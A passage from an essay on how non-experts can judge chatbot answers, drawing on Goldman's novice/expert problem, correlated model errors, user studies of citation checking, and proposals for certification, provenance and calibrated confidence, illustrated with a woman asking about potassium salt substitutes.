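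*No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem*, a reply to Goldman, accepts that criteria like his are useful, but argues that novices can't use them well enough to escape scepticism, because that would itself take expertise. This seems right about the harder judgements. The woman would need to know some medicine to tell whether a test on hospital cases is relevant to salt substitutes. But the argument seems too pessimistic about simpler questions, such as who paid for a trial or whether a warning applies to her pills.

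### When agreement counts

If the woman asks eight more chatbots and seven of them advise against the substitute, she may be tempted to go with the majority. Goldman shows when that would be a mistake. Suppose an expert, X, asserts a claim, H. His word multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the odds change again, by a factor of

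P(Y agrees | X asserts H and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H and H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same holds if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, provided Y is equally likely to agree when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

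Chatbots don't have to copy each other to fail this test, because they may simply make the same mistakes. Take two chatbots that are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Independent errors | Seven of ten errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 87 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 7 |
| They disagree | 18 | 6 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 99% | 93% |

With seven shared errors, hearing the same answer from the second chatbot raises her confidence from 90 per cent to only 93.

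Different models may make the same errors. Marchal and colleagues warn that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the systems' behaviour may converge, but they don't measure how often models err together. Searching the web wouldn't necessarily help, since two chatbots may find the same pages.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have usually learned from the same teachers and colleagues. A novice has at least as much reason not to assume that two chatbots are independent.

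In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting how many experts agree is often a bad idea, but he denies Goldman's general principle that an expert who isn't independent of another adds no further evidence. A follower's agreement might add evidence if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. For example, if a careful doctor always defers to a particular kidney specialist, her deference is some evidence that the specialist is good. A chatbot that shares another's training text hasn't chosen to defer to it, so its agreement doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

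Agreement between models can still be valuable when there are many ways to be wrong. Two models are unlikely to invent the same title, authors and year by chance, so a reference that several models give is probably real, as Naser found. But a yes-or-no question about potassium has only one wrong answer, and a popular misconception could lead every model to it.

### Style, plausibility, calibration and sampling

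Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, so he considers four other ways people decide whether to believe what they read.

People judge writers partly by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist has probably spent time among physicists and learned some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not what it says is true, so Magnus thinks its style is no reason to believe it. This still applies to better models, whose weakest claims are as fluent as their soundest.

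Readers also judge whether the content is plausible. Magnus thinks this works for rejecting claims. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a few philosophy papers, including three of his own. One of its answers attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows only the thesis's name can see that Popper and Lewis are wrong.

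Most mistakes are less obliging. When one of Heersmink's team asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, the answer was 1815. Only someone who already knew roughly when Leonardo lived would notice. (By July the answer was 1502.)

Magnus argues that plausibility is less useful for accepting claims. If a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little depends on it, that may be reason enough to believe her. But a chatbot, he says, gives no warning when it is only guessing, because it cannot tell a conjecture from an assertion. This is too strong for current models, which sometimes hedge or decline to answer. Still, they also invent references without warning, so a reader can't treat the absence of a warning as a sign of knowledge.

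Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it a little beyond that. This makes sense with people, because it would be a strange coincidence if an expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the novice's did. Magnus shows how it can fail with a chatbot. When he asked ChatGPT about his thesis without first raising a related topic, it answered that it had no information. When he started instead with inductive risk, a well-known related topic about the consequences of scientific error, it gave a fairly good answer. He then asked how inductive risk related to the thesis, and the answer ran to several paragraphs and was often terrible. A reader who tested the chatbot on inductive risk would have trusted it just before it went wrong, and her test question would have helped cause the mistake.

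A chatbot with web search could now look for the few papers that use the name, so this example may no longer work. The difficulty remains, because a model can be good on one topic and poor on a related one. Asking the question that matters in a new conversation would at least keep the test from influencing the answer.

The woman could also judge how far to trust a chatbot by checking some of its citations at random, instead of checking facts, but she would need a large sample. A chatbot whose citations fail 45 per cent of the time would pass five random checks in a row about one time in twenty. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten citations fail, she would have to check 29 without finding a bad one.

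Finally, a reader can check several sources and believe only what appears in more than one. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than consulting one once. He also asks why a reader who consults traditional sources as well should consult the chatbot at all.

Finding a source is often much harder than reading it. The woman might never have thought to search for the interaction between potassium and her pills, but once a chatbot mentions it, she can find it on the leaflet in the box. Heersmink and colleagues use the term "surrogate expert" for a tool that cannot testify but can point people to what real experts have written, which helps only if people then read it.

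### What readers do with citations

Readers mostly didn't check the citations in the one experiment here that measured it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions.

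Participants trusted answers more when they came with citations. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8 per cent. Some of those checks may have involved only hovering over a citation's number, which displayed the web address. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, but that may be because they were already suspicious.

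All the citations in this experiment were post-rationalised, meaning that ChatGPT wrote the answer first and a program then searched Google for related pages. So the participants who saw "valid" citations trusted the answers more because of sources that had played no part in producing them.

The data are from March 2024, and people who choose their own questions for a paid study have little reason to care about the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users. Nearly 95 per cent said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Among the most common methods were looking for information elsewhere online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources. These answers are consistent with the low rate in the experiment, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the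 time.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Some screenshots also showed source icons or a statement of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

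On a five-point scale, participants who saw a statement of confidence rated correct answers 3.77 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. Their ratings for high-confidence and low-confidence answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. Source icons made no reliable difference to perceived accuracy, but participants were looking at a screenshot and couldn't open the sources. Once the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust closely followed correctness and the labels no longer had an effect.

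Trust ratings don't show what people would do with an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is accepting or rejecting an answer in practice. For example, someone may rate an answer about medication highly and still check it with a pharmacist.

People who do check may not check independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again, and others stopped as soon as one source agreed. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), trust grew for 12 of 22 participants when an AI checker and manual tools agreed, and fell when they conflicted. Agreement is a good reason for more trust only if the tools can catch each other's errors.

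Researchers aren't necessarily more careful than other readers. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. The samples are small, but a reader shouldn't assume that anyone has opened the references in a published paper.

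### What a check is worth

Some invented figures show how much difference opening a source can make. Suppose that 80 per cent of a chatbot's claims are true. It attaches a citation to 95 per cent of its true claims and 90 per cent of its false ones. When the woman reads the cited sources, she finds support for 75 per cent of all the true claims and 15 per cent of all the false ones. Out of 100 claims:

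| What she knows about a claim | True claims | False claims | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot made it | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| It has a citation | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| The cited source supports it | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| It has a citation, but the source doesn't support it | 16 | 15 | 52% |

A citation alone raises the probability that a claim is true by only about one percentage point, because false claims get one nearly as often as true claims do. On these figures, the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment who trusted an answer more when they saw a link were mostly making a mistake. A reader who checks the citation and finds support for the claim has much stronger evidence, because she is five times as likely to find support for a true claim as for a false one. If she finds no support, the claim is about as likely to be false as true.

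The conclusion depends heavily on the 15 per cent figure, which could be higher if she poorly judges whether a paper supports the answer. For instance, she might skim the potassium paper and miss that all the participants were young male athletes.

She would also find support for more of the false claims if the citations were post-rationalised, because the chatbot would have searched for pages that agreed with its claims. If she found support for 60 per cent of the false claims, a successful check would make her only 83 per cent confident that a claim was true. She can protect herself by also searching for the opposite conclusion, for instance by looking up who should avoid potassium.

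Readers won't do this for every sentence, and they don't need to. Wrong advice about salt would only mean some bland dinners, but wrong advice about potassium could put someone on her drug in hospital. So she should spend her ten minutes checking the potassium advice. For a decision that serious, she should also speak to a pharmacist, even if the source seems to support the answer.

### Certificates, provenance and confidence

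Marchal and colleagues propose changes that would leave the reader less of this work. One is to agree on a threshold of competence for each field and have experts supervise tests before a system is widely used. The tests would check whether a system can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and whether its knowledge stays consistent as the world changes. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also revise what it has stored about the Church's views.

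Such a certificate would supply the expert appraisals that Goldman's novice needs, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works internally. It is probably the most useful proposal for the woman, provided it covers the version she is using and questions like hers. Somebody also has to decide how many errors are acceptable, and Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide.

They also want systems to provide, on request, an audit trail that sets out the tools a system used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would make its conclusion false. They acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out may sound plausible without describing how they reached the answer. Readers may also skip a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it has one. But a statement of what would make the conclusion false can be useful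 even if the rest of the trail is inaccurate. If the answer about potassium came with the line "this does not apply if you take a drug that makes the body retain potassium", the woman could act on that warning without knowing how the chatbot produced it.

Marchal and colleagues suggest tracing where information comes from with hard-to-forge credentials that record a system's developer, its version and the main data behind it. Signed records would show who created a piece of content and with what technology, and version numbers would make old test results easier to interpret. The records could also help readers count independent sources, if they showed that ten web pages all went back to one press release, but they wouldn't show that the press release was true. The fake studies of bixonimania could have carried valid signatures, because the people who uploaded them had written them. Marchal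 and colleagues also warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance.

When two systems disagree, a third could check both records and decide between them. It might catch a broken link or a misquoted paper. But on whether potassium is safe, it may share a mistake with one of the others, so the woman would still have to ask whether their agreement is evidence that the answer is right.

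Other proposals concern how confident an answer looks. An interface could mark a statement that rests on peer-reviewed consensus differently from one drawn from blogs. But if the model assigns the marks, their accuracy will depend on how well it weighs sources. Developers could also train models to report their uncertainty accurately. Marchal and colleagues say models often fail to do this.

A chatbot's stated confidence is calibrated if 80 per cent of the claims it marks "80 per cent" are true, and likewise for every other figure. Calibration alone doesn't make those figures useful. A chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time could mark every claim "80 per cent" and be perfectly calibrated, but a reader wouldn't know which claims to check. If it marked half its claims "98 per cent" and the other half "62 per cent", and both figures were accurate, she could focus on checking the 62 per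 cent group.

She would also have to know what the confidence percentage means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One user took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer. A reader who understands "85 per cent" that way has no reason to open the potassium paper.
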